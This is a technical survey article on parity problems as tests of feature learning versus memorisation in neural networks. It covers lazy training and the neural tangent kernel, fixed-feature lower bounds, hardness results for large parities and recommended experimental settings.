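# Parity problems as tests of feature learning versus memorisation in neural networks

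## Feature learning, memorisation and the parity function

A parity function takes a string of bits and reports whether an even or an odd number of certain chosen bits equal 1. The rule is simple to state but hard to learn from examples, so machine learning theorists have long used it as a hard case. More recently, researchers have used it to test neural networks. A modern network often has far more adjustable weights than training examples, enough to store the examples outright, yet still predicts well on new data. Because researchers know the exact rule behind parity data, they can check whether a network found that rule or got its good training score some other way. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) used data sets built from noisy parities to compare two kinds of network, and *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Leon, 2026) used a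 parity to study networks that fit their training data long before they generalise.

### The network

The simplest network for the test has two layers of weights. It takes n input bits, written as +1 or −1, and feeds them to r hidden units. The number r is the width. Unit j forms a weighted sum of the inputs and passes the result on if it is positive, or passes on zero if it is not. This on-off rule is the rectified linear unit, ReLU. The output is a weighted sum over the hidden units:

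f(x) = a₁·ReLU(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aᵣ·ReLU(wᵣ·x + bᵣ)

The sign of f(x) is the predicted label. Gradient descent starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to reduce the error on m training examples. Training accuracy is the share of those examples that the network labels correctly, and test accuracy is the share of fresh inputs it labels correctly. One parity network in *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) has n = 40 inputs, r = 1,000 hidden units and no bias terms b, so it has 40,000 weights into the hidden layer and 1,000 out of it.

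A network is overparameterised when it has enough parameters to fit any labelling of its training set, including a meaningless one. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) proved in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that a two-layer ReLU network with 2m + n weights can do this for any m distinct inputs of dimension n. Their construction picks a direction, unrelated to what the inputs mean, along which all the inputs land at different points, and gives every hidden unit that direction. The biases are set so that one new unit switches on just before each point. Each example therefore activates one unit that no earlier example along the line has activated, and that unit's output weight can be set to give the example its assigned label.

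### A hidden layer that moves and one that stays put

Gradient descent can fit the labels in two ways. In the first, feature learning, it changes the hidden weights until some units respond to the input directions that determine the label. In the second, the hidden weights stay close to their random starting values, and many tiny adjustments add up to the right outputs. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) called this lazy training in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. A lazy network amounts to a linear model on features fixed by its random initial weights.

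Chizat and colleagues explain this by the scale of the network's output. If the output is multiplied by a large factor, a tiny change in the weights is enough to fit the labels, so training ends before the hidden layer has changed noticeably. They illustrated this with a two-layer ReLU network trained on data generated by three "true" hidden units. The network's hidden units turned towards the three true directions when the starting weights were small, but barely moved when they were large. Training error was near zero in both cases, but predictions on new inputs got worse as the starting weights grew, until the network did exactly as well as its own linear approximation.

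Very wide networks can be lazy too. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, described them with a function that compares two inputs, the neural tangent kernel or NTK:

K(x, x′) = Σₚ ∂f(x)/∂θₚ · ∂f(x′)/∂θₚ

The sum runs over every weight θₚ in the network. K(x, x′) is large when the weight changes that raise the output on x′ also raise it on x. Jacot and colleagues proved that as the width goes to infinity, the kernel stops depending on the random draw of the weights and stays constant throughout training. A network in that limit predicts by comparing a new input with every training input, using a similarity measure that does not depend on the labels. Their result depends on how they scaled the weights with the width. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) notes that there are other infinite-width limits in which the network is not lazy, and that these can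 outperform the lazy one.

A change in the neural tangent kernel (NTK) during training does not by itself amount to feature learning. In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) measured how far the NTK shifts during training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The shift was about the same whether they trained on true or shuffled labels. To gauge whether the new features are useful, they instead proposed subtracting the trained network's test error from that of the NTK model, at the same number of training examples.

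### Why a perfect training score proves little

In the best-known experiment on this point, now ten years old, Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, once with the true labels and once with random labels. Guessing among the ten classes gives about 10% accuracy.

| Network | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 512 units | true | 100% | 50.51% |
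| One hidden layer, 512 units | random | 99.34% | 10.61% |
| Small Inception (convolutional) | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception (convolutional) | random | 100% | 9.78% |

The smaller of these networks has 1,209,866 parameters, about 24 for every training image. Random labels lengthened training by only a small constant factor and required no retuning. A network can therefore reach nearly 100% training accuracy whether it has learned a good deal about photographs or nothing that applies to new ones.

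This result upset the standard theory of the time, which explained good prediction by limits on what a class of models can fit. As the retrospective blog post *The paper that killed deep learning theory* explains, the networks and the training algorithm are the same in both conditions, so no measure that depends only on them can explain why networks generalise in one condition and not the other. There is still no replacement. In many newer accounts, training favours the simplest of the models that fit the data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) object in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that no theorem ties this kind of simplicity to good prediction. For now, the only way to find out what a network has learned is to test it.

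Test accuracy on natural data separates the two conditions in the table, but high accuracy is weak evidence that the hidden layer learned anything. Zhang and colleagues also fitted models whose features never change. A fixed kernel applied to raw pixels got 1.2% test error on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, a linear fit on top of 32,000 random, untrained filters got 17% test error, far better than the trained 512-unit network in the table. Liu and Lu (2026) add in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* that unseen examples share local patterns with the training data, so a network can score well through shortcuts without having learned the rule.

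### Three alternatives to feature learning

There are three ways to reach a high score without learning the right features, and each calls for its own check.

Memorisation in the plain sense means storing examples, so that the network fits each training example separately in a way that does not help it predict unseen inputs. Measuring accuracy on new inputs reveals this, provided those inputs are not too similar to the stored ones.

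A lazy network may predict quite well without learning features if its random features happen to suit the task, as random filters did on photographs. Testing on fresh inputs will not reveal this, so the experimenter has to train a fixed-feature model on the same data and see whether the original network beats it.

**Fitting wrong labels.** Real training sets contain some wrong labels, and an overparameterised network can fit those too. Suppose a share η of the training labels is wrong. A network that has learned only the rule has a training accuracy of 1 − η. A network with 100% training accuracy has also memorised the wrong labels, which is called noise fitting. The relevant measure is then clean test accuracy, which is accuracy on unseen inputs labelled by the true rule.

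A network can learn features and memorise at the same time, and the balance between the two may change during training. Liu and Lu trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113, with up to 80% of the training labels replaced by wrong ones. At that level of noise the raw predictions on new sums were poor, but the weights still contained the rule. When Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each hidden unit's weights, test accuracy rose to nearly 100%, while the discarded part could still reproduce most of the wrong labels. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, used a calculation from statistical physics and found that feature learning and memorisation run on separate time scales, and that a network can lose features again if training goes on long enough.

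### The parity function

Write each bit as +1 or −1, with −1 standing for a bit that is set. For a chosen subset S of the n positions, the parity function is the product of the bits in S:

χ_S(x) = ∏ xᵢ over all i in S

The label is the product of the bits in S, so it is +1 when the number of −1s in S is even and −1 when it is odd. Flipping any one bit in S flips the label, whatever the other bits are, and flipping a bit outside S has no effect on it. If S contains k positions, the bits there are called relevant and the other n − k are called distractors. When k is much smaller than n, the problem is called sparse parity, or (n,k)-parity. The learner is given inputs drawn uniformly at random and their labels, but not S.

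The smallest interesting case has n = 3 and k = 2. If S = {1, 2}, the label is x₁x₂ and x₃ is a distractor.

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The first bit agrees with the label in rows 1, 2, 5 and 6, the second in rows 1 to 4, and the third in rows 1, 4, 6 and 7. Each bit matches the label on exactly four of the eight inputs, so individually the two bits that determine the label are no more predictive than the irrelevant third bit. Wrong pairs are no more predictive either. For example, x₁x₃ matches the label only when x₂ and x₃ are equal, which is also true of four of the eight inputs.

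The same holds for any n and any two different subsets S and T. Since every xᵢ² equals 1, the bits that S and T share cancel, so χ_S(x)·χ_T(x) is the product of the bits in exactly one of the two subsets. Those bits are independent and each averages zero, so their product also averages zero. If S = T, no bits remain and the average is 1.

Different parities are therefore uncorrelated under uniform inputs. There are 2ⁿ of them, and they form a basis, so every function on n-bit strings can be written as a weighted sum of parities in exactly one way (*Analysis of Boolean Functions*, workshop notes, 2012). The weights are the function's Fourier coefficients, and each is the average product of the function and the corresponding parity. A parity itself has a single coefficient of 1, and all its others are 0.

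### Why parity suits the test

A partly correct guess at the relevant bits of a parity does no better than chance. With n = 40 and k = 3 there are 9,880 possible triples, and every wrong one agrees with the label on half of all inputs, even if two of its three bits are right. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) notes that a learner who guesses a subset therefore cannot use correlations to find out which of its members are correct. More generally, any function that leaves out even one relevant bit is right half the time, because that bit is equally likely to be +1 or −1 and flipping it flips the label. A network can classify photographs better than chance after learning only part of the pattern, but on a parity, test accuracy well above 50% means that the network is using all k relevant bits in some form.

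The experimenter also knows the right features in advance. Göring and colleagues point out that in most tasks the relevant features are unknown, so a network's features cannot be checked against them. With a parity, it is enough to check whether the hidden weights on the k relevant bits have grown larger than those on the distractors. Uniform inputs also remove ambiguity about where the features came from. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reported that networks trained on images with random labels still learn properties of the images. Uniform bits have no such structure, and all n positions are alike without the labels, so a hidden layer that singles out S can only have learned it from the labels.

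Stored examples help little with new inputs because close neighbours almost never turn up in the training set. In the (40,3) problem, two strings that differ in a single random position share a label 37 times out of 40. But among 1,000 random training strings, the one nearest to a new input typically differs from it in about ten positions, and copying its label is right only about 55% of the time. Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux, in *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines*, argued more generally that learners which rely on similarity to nearby examples do badly on functions that vary a lot. Methods with fixed features also struggle. According to *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025), fixed kernels need a number of samples that grows faster than any polynomial in n and k.

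Finally, the experimenter can set n, k, m and η separately. The values of n and k determine how hard it is to find S. The sample size m can then vary without making the problem ambiguous, since very few examples are enough in principle to identify the rule. Each clean example rules out about half of the wrong triples, so after 20 examples of the (40,3) problem the chance that any wrong triple still fits them all is below 1%. A network that fails with 1,000 examples has therefore failed to find a rule that the data were sufficient to identify. The share η of flipped labels can also be changed without affecting S or the clean test set.

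## Choosing which parity problem to use

Versions of the parity problem differ in how many bits determine the label and in how the inputs are laid out. The same test score can mean different things on different versions.

| Problem | What determines the label | What success shows | What failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-bit XOR (k = 2) | The product of 2 hidden bits | Feature learning, if the sample is too small for fixed features | Usually a fault in the set-up |
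| Sparse parity (k = 3 or 4) | The product of 3 or 4 hidden bits | The same, over a wider range of sample sizes | Memorisation if training accuracy is high, otherwise poor optimisation |
| Full or almost-full parity | The product of all n bits, or all but a few | Often just a lucky choice of starting weights | Very little, because ordinary training fails anyway |
| XOR cluster data | Which pair of opposite clusters the point belongs to | The network found the cluster directions, or compared new points with stored ones | Memorisation, if training accuracy is high |
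| Multitask sparse parity | The product of 3 hidden bits, which a control input selects | Which subtasks the network learned, if each has its own score | Too few examples or hidden units for the rarer subtasks |

### Two to four relevant bits

With k = 2 the parity is the exclusive-or function, XOR, up to a sign, and theorists can follow training in more detail than on any larger parity. Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, analysed a two-layer ReLU network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a small random batch of examples for each step. The network learns two-bit XOR from about n examples, apart from logarithmic factors, while the NTK needs about n². At n = 40 that is roughly 40 examples against 1,600, so a network that does well on 5,000 may have learned features or fitted fixed ones, and you can't tell which from its score.

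Kernel methods need on the order of nᵏ examples to learn a function of degree k, as Glasgow notes, so adding a third relevant bit at n = 40 raises the requirement from roughly 1,600 examples to 64,000. This leaves a much larger range of sample sizes in which a model with fixed features should fail and a network that learns features can still succeed.

Ordinary training can solve parities of this size. In 2022 Barak and colleagues tried fifteen network configurations on every combination of n = 10, 20 or 30 and k = 2, 3 or 4, with batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. In every case, at least 5 of 25 random starts reached 100% test accuracy within 100,000 steps with at least one of the four learning rates tried. A single failed run is therefore weak evidence that a network can't learn a parity, since up to four in five starts could fail on a problem the network was able to solve.

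Small parities also have short solutions. A parity depends on its relevant bits only through their sum, X. For k = 3 the sum can be −3, −1, 1 or 3, and the corresponding labels are −1, +1, −1 and +1. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, give a formula that reproduces this zigzag:

1 + 2·ReLU(X − 1) − ReLU(X + 1) − ReLU(−X − 1)

The rule requires four hidden units if the constant is counted as one. A network with 1,000 hidden units has 250 times as many as that, which leaves spare capacity for memorisation.

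### XOR clusters

Two-bit XOR also has a geometric form. The two relevant bits pick one of four corners of a square, opposite corners share a label, and the other n − 2 bits scatter the points around each corner. XOR cluster data keep this layout but replace the bits with continuous noise. *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) places one class around +μ₁ and −μ₁ and the other around +μ₂ and −μ₂, where μ₁ and μ₂ are perpendicular vectors. The points have Gaussian noise in every direction, and a share η of the labels is wrong.

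This version suits studies of how networks fit noisy labels. Xu and colleagues assume far more input dimensions than training examples, which makes the training points nearly perpendicular to one another. The network can then fit one point's wrong label with little effect on its output at the others. They prove that the network can fit every label after one training step while its clean test accuracy is still near chance, and that it generalises later.

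The clusters also weaken the test in another way. Under the same assumptions, their centres are far enough apart that a new point is closer to training points from its own cluster than to any others, so a majority vote among the nearest stored examples would also predict well. Leon used both sparse parity and noisy XOR in 2026 because both hide a compact rule among a large amount of irrelevant variation, but a learner that relies on stored neighbours fails only on sparse parity.

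### Several parities in one data set

Learning a single sparse parity is close to all-or-nothing, so multitask sparse parity is better suited to questions about partial learning. Michaud, Liu and colleagues introduced it in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). Each input has a row of control bits and a row of n task bits. Exactly one control bit is on, and it selects the k task bits whose parity is the label. The i-th most common subtask appears with frequency proportional to 1/i^(α+1), where α sets how steeply the frequencies fall.

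Their experiments used 500 subtasks, n = 100, k = 3 and α = 0.4, with 10 to 500 hidden units and between 10,000 and 5 million training examples. Average test loss fell smoothly as either the network or the data set grew, but each subtask had a rough scale below which the network did not learn it and above which it did. Networks generally learned the common subtasks at smaller scales.

Overall accuracy is misleading on such data. At these settings, the most common subtask supplies about a third of the examples and the rarest about one in 17,000. A network that had learned only the ten most common subtasks and guessed on the other 490 would score about 87%, so each subtask needs its own test score. Michaud and colleagues recorded each network at the point in training where its test loss was lowest, so their curves do not show how much the network would memorise with further training.

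Later work has found limits to the design. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) objects that the subtasks are independent, and lets several control bits be on at once. With two on, the label is the parity of both subsets together, or six bits if each subset has three and they do not overlap. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reran the original problem with different settings of Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. The rate at which loss fell never precisely matched the frequency exponent α, although a simple account of the scaling predicts that it would. The problem is more reliable for showing which subtasks a network has learned than for predicting exact scaling curves.

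### Why k cannot simply be raised

Raising k to make the test stricter adds little to the amount of data needed to identify the rule. The calculation that gave 20 examples for the (40,3) problem gives 24 for k = 4 and 44 for k = 20, even though there are about 138 billion ways to choose 20 of the 40 bits.

Barak and colleagues found that the number of gradient descent steps needed to find the rule grew roughly as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k, and that this growth became steeper on larger problems. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) compares the hidden layer needed to express a parity with the one needed to discover it. A number of units proportional to k is enough to express the parity once the subset is known. Discovering it, in the paper's idealised model of training on fresh examples, requires the number of examples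 multiplied by the effective width to reach about nᵏ⁻¹, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on k. Effective width is the number of substantially different responses among the hidden units. At n = 40 the product is 1,600 for k = 3, 64,000 for k = 4 and 2.56 million for k = 5.

For much larger k there are proofs that training fails. The older ones concern the family of all parities. Kearns showed in 1998 that, for any learner that uses only approximate averages over the data, there is some parity on n bits that takes exponentially many averages to learn. The hard parity can differ from one learner to the next, so the result cannot explain why training fails on one particular parity. No result that covered every learner could explain this either, because a program that ignores the data and always outputs x₁x₂…xₙ gets the full parity right.

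Shoshani and Shamir (2025) closed part of this gap in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*. Their theorem covers every fixed parity above a minimal size, but only for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and Gaussian random starting weights, trained by perturbed gradient descent. Each training step follows the exact gradient of the loss, averaged over all 2ⁿ inputs, plus random noise. The loss is minus the average product of the network's output and the label. It is 0 for a network that always outputs 0 and −1 for one that reproduces the parity exactly, which k + 1 hidden units are enough to do. With high probability, the loss after training is still within exp(−k/18) of 0, unless the width or the number of steps is exponentially large in k.

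The proof depends on the training signal being weak. A ReLU unit is on for some inputs and off for others, and the gradient for its weights depends on how strongly this on-off pattern correlates with the parity. For a unit with no bias term and random Gaussian weights, the average squared correlation is below 6·exp(−k/4). At k = 100, the typical correlation is therefore below 0.00001. The noise in each step is then much larger than the gradient, so the weights drift at random. Some weight vectors give a strong correlation, such as one with equal weights on the relevant bits and zeros elsewhere, but random drift is very unlikely to reach them.

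With 1,000 hidden units, starting weights and noise of standard deviation 1, and 10,000 steps, the theorem applies only from about k = 1,800, so it does not cover k = 3 or even k = 20. Shoshani and Shamir also leave open whether the result extends to SGD on individual examples, and they prove it for the more usual squared loss only with a single hidden unit. For the values of k that people test, the evidence against choosing a large k is mostly experimental.

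### Full and almost-full parities

The full parity, where S contains all n bits, leaves no subset to find, but whether a network can learn it still depends on the starting weights. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning High-Degree Parities* that a two-layer ReLU network whose hidden weights each start at +1 or −1 at random can learn the full parity perfectly in a number of steps polynomial in n. The same holds for almost-full parities, which leave out a fixed number of bits. With Gaussian starting weights and noisy gradient descent on the same loss, the network does no better than guessing on any parity of at least n/2 bits, unless its size or training time is exponential in n.

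Weights of ±1 are special because each hidden unit's weighted sum determines the label, up to a sign that is fixed for that unit. Let q be the number of positions where the unit's weight and the input bit have opposite signs. The weighted sum is n − 2q, so it determines q, and the product of the input bits is the product of the unit's weights multiplied by (−1)^q. The random hidden layer therefore already has the information needed to compute the label, and training only has to combine its units.

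One proof by Abbe and colleagues shows that a network can learn the full parity on n bits by training only its output weights. A single step of gradient descent is enough if the hidden layer has on the order of n⁴ ReLU units. A network can therefore score 100% on a full parity without any feature learning.

The exception is also fragile. In experiments with n = 50 and three hidden layers, Abbe and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the ±1 weights, and test accuracy fell as the noise grew. Networks still learned something with noise of standard deviation 0.1 or 0.2, but not on larger inputs. Setting a fraction of the weights to zero, or drawing them from −2, −1, 1 and 2, also prevented learning.

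Training can stall without getting trapped at a spurious local minimum, a setting of the weights that is not the best one but that no small change improves. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using tree tensor networks, which are trees of small tables of trainable numbers. For the full parity, each table computes the XOR of its two inputs and passes the result up the tree, so n − 1 tables are enough. Furman and colleagues proved that there are no spurious local minima among settings that use the smallest possible weights for the function they compute, and they checked this theorem in the proof assistant Lean. From any imperfect setting that doesn't use the smallest possible weights, there is a path to a lower loss along which the loss never rises.

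Such a path can be very flat. If every table entry is ½, the network gives both answers equal weight whatever the input, and the gradient is zero. Near this point, moving a distance ρ lowers the loss by at most a constant times ρ^(n/2+1). With n = 32 the exponent is 17, so a move of 0.1 lowers the loss by at most 10⁻¹⁷ times that constant. Furman and colleagues do not prove that training visits this point, and their result is for a tree tensor network, not a ReLU network. But it shows that a network can have a perfect solution and no spurious minima of this kind, and still have a region where the loss is almost too flat for gradient descent to make progress.

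### Telling failed training from memorisation

Chance-level test accuracy on a large parity is therefore not evidence of memorisation. In Shoshani and Shamir's theorem, every training step averages over all possible inputs, so there is no training set to memorise, and the network still learns nothing.

Training accuracy distinguishes a network that has memorised its examples from one that has learned nothing. Paren's experiments from October 2026, in which k was half the number of bits, show both cases. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, had 10,000 steps to learn a parity of 9 out of 18 bits. With 2,400 training examples, it reached 99.3% training accuracy and 53.7% test accuracy, which is memorisation. With 80,000 examples, it reached 50.6% training accuracy and 50.1% test accuracy, so it had neither memorised the examples nor learned the parity. With 100,000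 steps on the same number of examples, training and test accuracy both reached 100%.

Test accuracy alone would not have distinguished the two failures. Even in the first case, the transformer had enough examples to identify the right 9 bits, which takes about 23, but it fitted the examples before it found the rule.

### Recommended settings

The best default is n = 40 and k = 3. Ordinary training can find the right triple, and there are about a trillion possible inputs, so test strings practically never appear in the training set. It is also the case that recurs in the literature, which makes results easy to compare. Merrill and colleagues used it in 2023 with m = 1,000 and r = 1,000, and *Two Speeds of Learning* took it up again in 2026. The other settings in the 2023 experiments are a reasonable starting point:

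- batches of 32 examples and a learning rate of 0.1;
- the hinge loss, which stops penalising an example once the network gets it right by a fixed margin;
- weight decay of 0.01, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step.

Their test set of 100 strings was too small, because a network that guesses would often score anywhere between 40% and 60%. Fresh parity examples are easy to generate, and the 8,192 test strings that Barak and colleagues used reduce the standard error near chance accuracy to about half a percentage point. At least five random starts are also sensible, with more if some fail.

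A run with n = 20 and k = 3 before the main experiment is a useful check that the code works. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks trained on about 300 or about 2,000 examples of this problem reached 100% test accuracy without a delay. If a network fails on it, the training settings are probably wrong.

A sensible harder test is k = 4 at n = 40, where Merrill and colleagues saw the same late jump in test accuracy as at k = 3. On still harder problems, a failure is informative only if some network of similar size has solved the same problem, for example with more training steps. Two-bit XOR is best kept for comparisons with theory, XOR clusters for experiments with wrong labels, and multitask parity for studying which rules a network learns first.

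## Comparing against a model whose features are fixed

A network that scores 100% on new parity strings has not necessarily learned features, because a model with fixed features can learn the same parity from enough examples. A short proof gives an upper bound on how well any fixed-feature model can do with a given number of examples.

### The limit on fixed features

A fixed-feature model outputs a weighted sum of features of the input x, and training changes only those weights. Its kernel K(x, x′) multiplies each feature of x by the same feature of x′ and adds up the products. For the NTK, the features are the derivatives of the network's output with respect to each of its weights.

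After training on m inputs, the predictor has the form

f̂(x) = β₁K(x₁, x) + … + βₘK(xₘ, x)

Training can only move the weights along the feature vectors of the m training examples. A weight change at right angles to all of these vectors would not alter any training prediction, so gradient descent from zero never makes such a change, and a penalty on large weights would remove it.

The labels affect only the m coefficients β. The functions K(xᵢ, ·) depend on the kernel and the training inputs, which carry no information about S. The predictor therefore lies in a space of at most m dimensions that does not depend on the labels.

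The next step uses the fact that different parities are uncorrelated. Write ⟨f, g⟩ for the average product of f and g over all inputs. Choose functions e₁, …, eₘ that span the space, with ⟨eᵢ, eⱼ⟩ = 0 for i ≠ j and ⟨eⱼ, eⱼ⟩ = 1. The function in the space that comes closest to χ_S has squared error

1 − ⟨e₁, χ_S⟩² − … − ⟨eₘ, χ_S⟩²

Parities form a basis, so for any single eⱼ the terms ⟨eⱼ, χ_S⟩² add up to 1 over all 2ⁿ subsets, and to at most 1 over the subsets of size k. Over all m functions, the total for size k is at most m. There are C(n,k) subsets of size k, so on average over them

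squared error ≥ 1 − m / C(n,k)

A model that always outputs 0 has a squared error of 1. In the (40,3) problem, C(n,k) is 9,880, so with 1,000 examples any fixed-feature model has an average squared error of at least 1 − 1,000/9,880, or about 0.90. The table gives this lower bound for other cases with n = 40.

| Relevant bits | Possible subsets | m = 100 | m = 1,000 | m = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
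| 2 | 780 | 0.87 | no limit | no limit |
| 3 | 9,880 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 91,390 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The average over subsets is needed because someone who knew S could build a kernel with χ_S as one of its features. For the NTK of an ordinary fully connected network, the average is also the expected error for each subset. The network's random starting weights are drawn from the same distribution for every input position, so no triple is easier to learn than another.

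In *Approximate is Good Enough*, Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020) proved a version of this limit that also covers features drawn at random. They showed that learning the class of all n-bit parities takes at least (1 − 2ε)·2ⁿ examples, where ε is half the squared error. Replacing 2ⁿ with C(n,k) restricts the result to k-bit parities and gives the formula above.

*The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) replaced the inequality with an exact total. It defines the learnability of a function as the function's average product with the model's prediction, after the model has trained on that function's labels. For kernel regression without a penalty on large weights, the learnabilities of all 2ⁿ parities add up to exactly m, and with a penalty they add up to less. The better a kernel learns short parities, the less learnability is left for longer ones. If a kernel learned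 every parity of at most two bits perfectly, those parities would account for 821 of the total of 1,000. The 9,880 three-bit parities would then have an average learnability of less than 0.02.

### Squared error is not accuracy

A model can have a large squared error and still get every label right. If it always outputs 0.05 times the correct label, its squared error is 0.95², or about 0.90, and its accuracy is 100%. The limit therefore does not prove that a kernel would classify badly after 1,000 examples.

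Kamath and colleagues explain why a similar limit on accuracy is hard to prove. A strong limit for parities, or for any other explicitly described class of functions, would also show that certain two-layer circuits must be very large, which was a long-standing open problem when they wrote. They did prove a limit on accuracy for a much simpler class, in which the label is one hidden bit of the input. Fixed-feature models need a number of examples proportional to n to learn this class, while a direct search needs only about log n.

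Barak and colleagues state a theorem that seems to go further. It covers models with D features, where each input's feature vector has length at most 1 and the weight vector has length at most R. If D·R² is less than ε²·C(n,k), the model's loss is above 1 − ε on some subset S. This makes sense for the hinge loss, which is 1 for a model that always outputs 0. But the theorem as printed also covers the share of wrong answers, and there it can't be right, because a model that always answers +1 is wrong only half the time. No theorem can force that share above 0.9, for example. The experimenter has to measure the accuracy of a fixed-feature model on three or more bits.

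### Two-bit XOR

*Regularization Matters* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proves a limit on accuracy for two relevant bits. Its inputs have two informative coordinates and n − 2 random bits. The informative pair is (+1, 0) or (−1, 0) for one class and (0, +1) or (0, −1) for the other, which is the XOR square turned by 45 degrees. With up to n² examples, every predictor built from the NTK, whatever its coefficients, almost certainly misclassifies at least a constant share of new inputs, even at infinite width.

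Wei and colleagues explain that the NTK spreads its weight over infinitely many random features and would need very large weights to concentrate on the few useful ones. It therefore fits the training labels mostly with uninformative features, which add errors on new inputs. A network that can train its hidden weights needs only four units, one for each direction of the two informative coordinates. They proved that the network with the lowest training loss, plus a small penalty on the weights, has an error of at most about √(n/m), so a number of examples proportional to n is enough. This bound doesn't show that training finds that network, but they separately showed that noisy gradient descent does so in the limit of infinite width.

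*Feature selection with gradient descent on two-layer networks in low-rotation regimes* (Telgarsky, 2022) attributes the gap between n and n² to the margin, which is how far the worst example lies on the right side of the decision boundary after the weights are scaled to a standard size. The number of examples needed grows as one over the margin squared. On two-bit parity with inputs scaled to length 1, the margin shrinks as 1/n for the NTK but only as 1/√n for the best network.

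Proofs that gradient descent can get the benefit of the larger margin have been harder to find, as the results for two-bit parity show:

| Result | What training changes | Width | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, NTK | Weights on fixed features | Infinite | More than about n² |
| Telgarsky, ordinary SGD | Both layers | About n² | About n² |
| Barak and colleagues, two stages | Hidden layer in the first step, then the output layer | Independent of n | About n⁴ |
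| Telgarsky, fixed directions | Output weights and the lengths of the hidden weights | About nⁿ | About n |
| Glasgow, minibatch SGD | Both layers | Between a power of log n and a power of n | About n, times powers of log n |

The example counts for trained networks are upper bounds from proofs, so a real network may need fewer. In Telgarsky's result for ordinary SGD, the weights can move much further than the NTK approximation allows, yet the guarantee is no better than a kernel's. Large weight changes are therefore not enough to show an advantage over fixed features.

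In Telgarsky's other result, a network learns the parity from n examples while every hidden unit keeps its random starting direction. Training changes only each unit's length and output weight. The network is so wide that some units already point in useful directions, and training makes these grow faster than the rest. The method is impractical, because the required width, nⁿ, is more than 10⁶⁴ at n = 40. But the result shows that a model with trainable lengths is not a fixed-feature model, so a fixed-feature baseline must freeze the lengths of the hidden weights as well as their directions.

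### How ordinary training learns two bits

Glasgow's proof that ordinary minibatch training needs only about n examples divides training into two phases.

In the first phase, the network's output is close to zero, so each hidden unit changes almost as if the others were absent. Each input is the sum of z, which holds its two relevant bits, and ξ, which holds its distractors. The inputs z + ξ and −z + ξ are equally likely and have the same label, because flipping both relevant bits leaves their product unchanged. If a ReLU unit is on for both inputs, their effects on its two relevant weights cancel, and if it is off for both, they have no effect. Only pairs where the unit is on for one input and off for the other produce a net change in those weights. Such pairs are more common when the unit's relevant weights are larger compared with its other weights.

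The push is therefore proportional to the signal already present. The signal starts at only about 1/√n of the length of the unit's weight vector, but it grows exponentially. Training pushes a unit with a positive output weight towards the diagonal of the XOR square whose corners have label +1, and shrinks its component along the other diagonal. For a unit with a negative output weight, the two diagonals are swapped. After a number of steps proportional to log n, at least a tenth of the units point towards each of the four corners, and the signal dominates in those units.

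In the second phase, the hidden and output weights of the informative units reinforce each other, so these units outgrow the uninformative ones. The corner that the network classifies least confidently produces the largest gradients, so the units that help classify it grow fastest, and the network's confidence evens out across the four corners. Glasgow notes that this argument needs both layers to train together. If the output weights stayed fixed, the uninformative units could grow at a similar rate, and the result might not hold.

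The theorem assumes that every training step uses a fresh batch of at least about n examples, so the network never sees the same example twice and memorising examples would not help it. A parity test usually reuses the same m examples many times, and Glasgow says that a proof for that case would need other tools. The theorem also holds only for sufficiently large n, with unspecified constants. The comparison of 40 with 1,600 examples at n = 40 therefore shows how the requirements scale, but does not predict how many examples a particular network will need.

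### The full parity

The counting argument gives no useful limit for the full parity, because there is only one subset of size n and 1 − m/C(n,k) is already zero at m = 1. A kernel whose only feature is the product of all the bits would learn the full parity from one example.

The NTK is not free to have such a feature. For a fully connected network with Gaussian starting weights it is rotation-invariant, which means that it depends only on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them. Simon and colleagues show that the full parity is then the hardest case. Suppose n is odd. Among the 2ⁿ⁻¹ parities with an odd number of bits, the kernel favours shorter ones over longer ones, so the full parity has the smallest learnability. All the learnabilities together add up to at most m, so this one is at most m/2ⁿ⁻¹, and

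squared error ≥ (1 − m / 2ⁿ⁻¹)²

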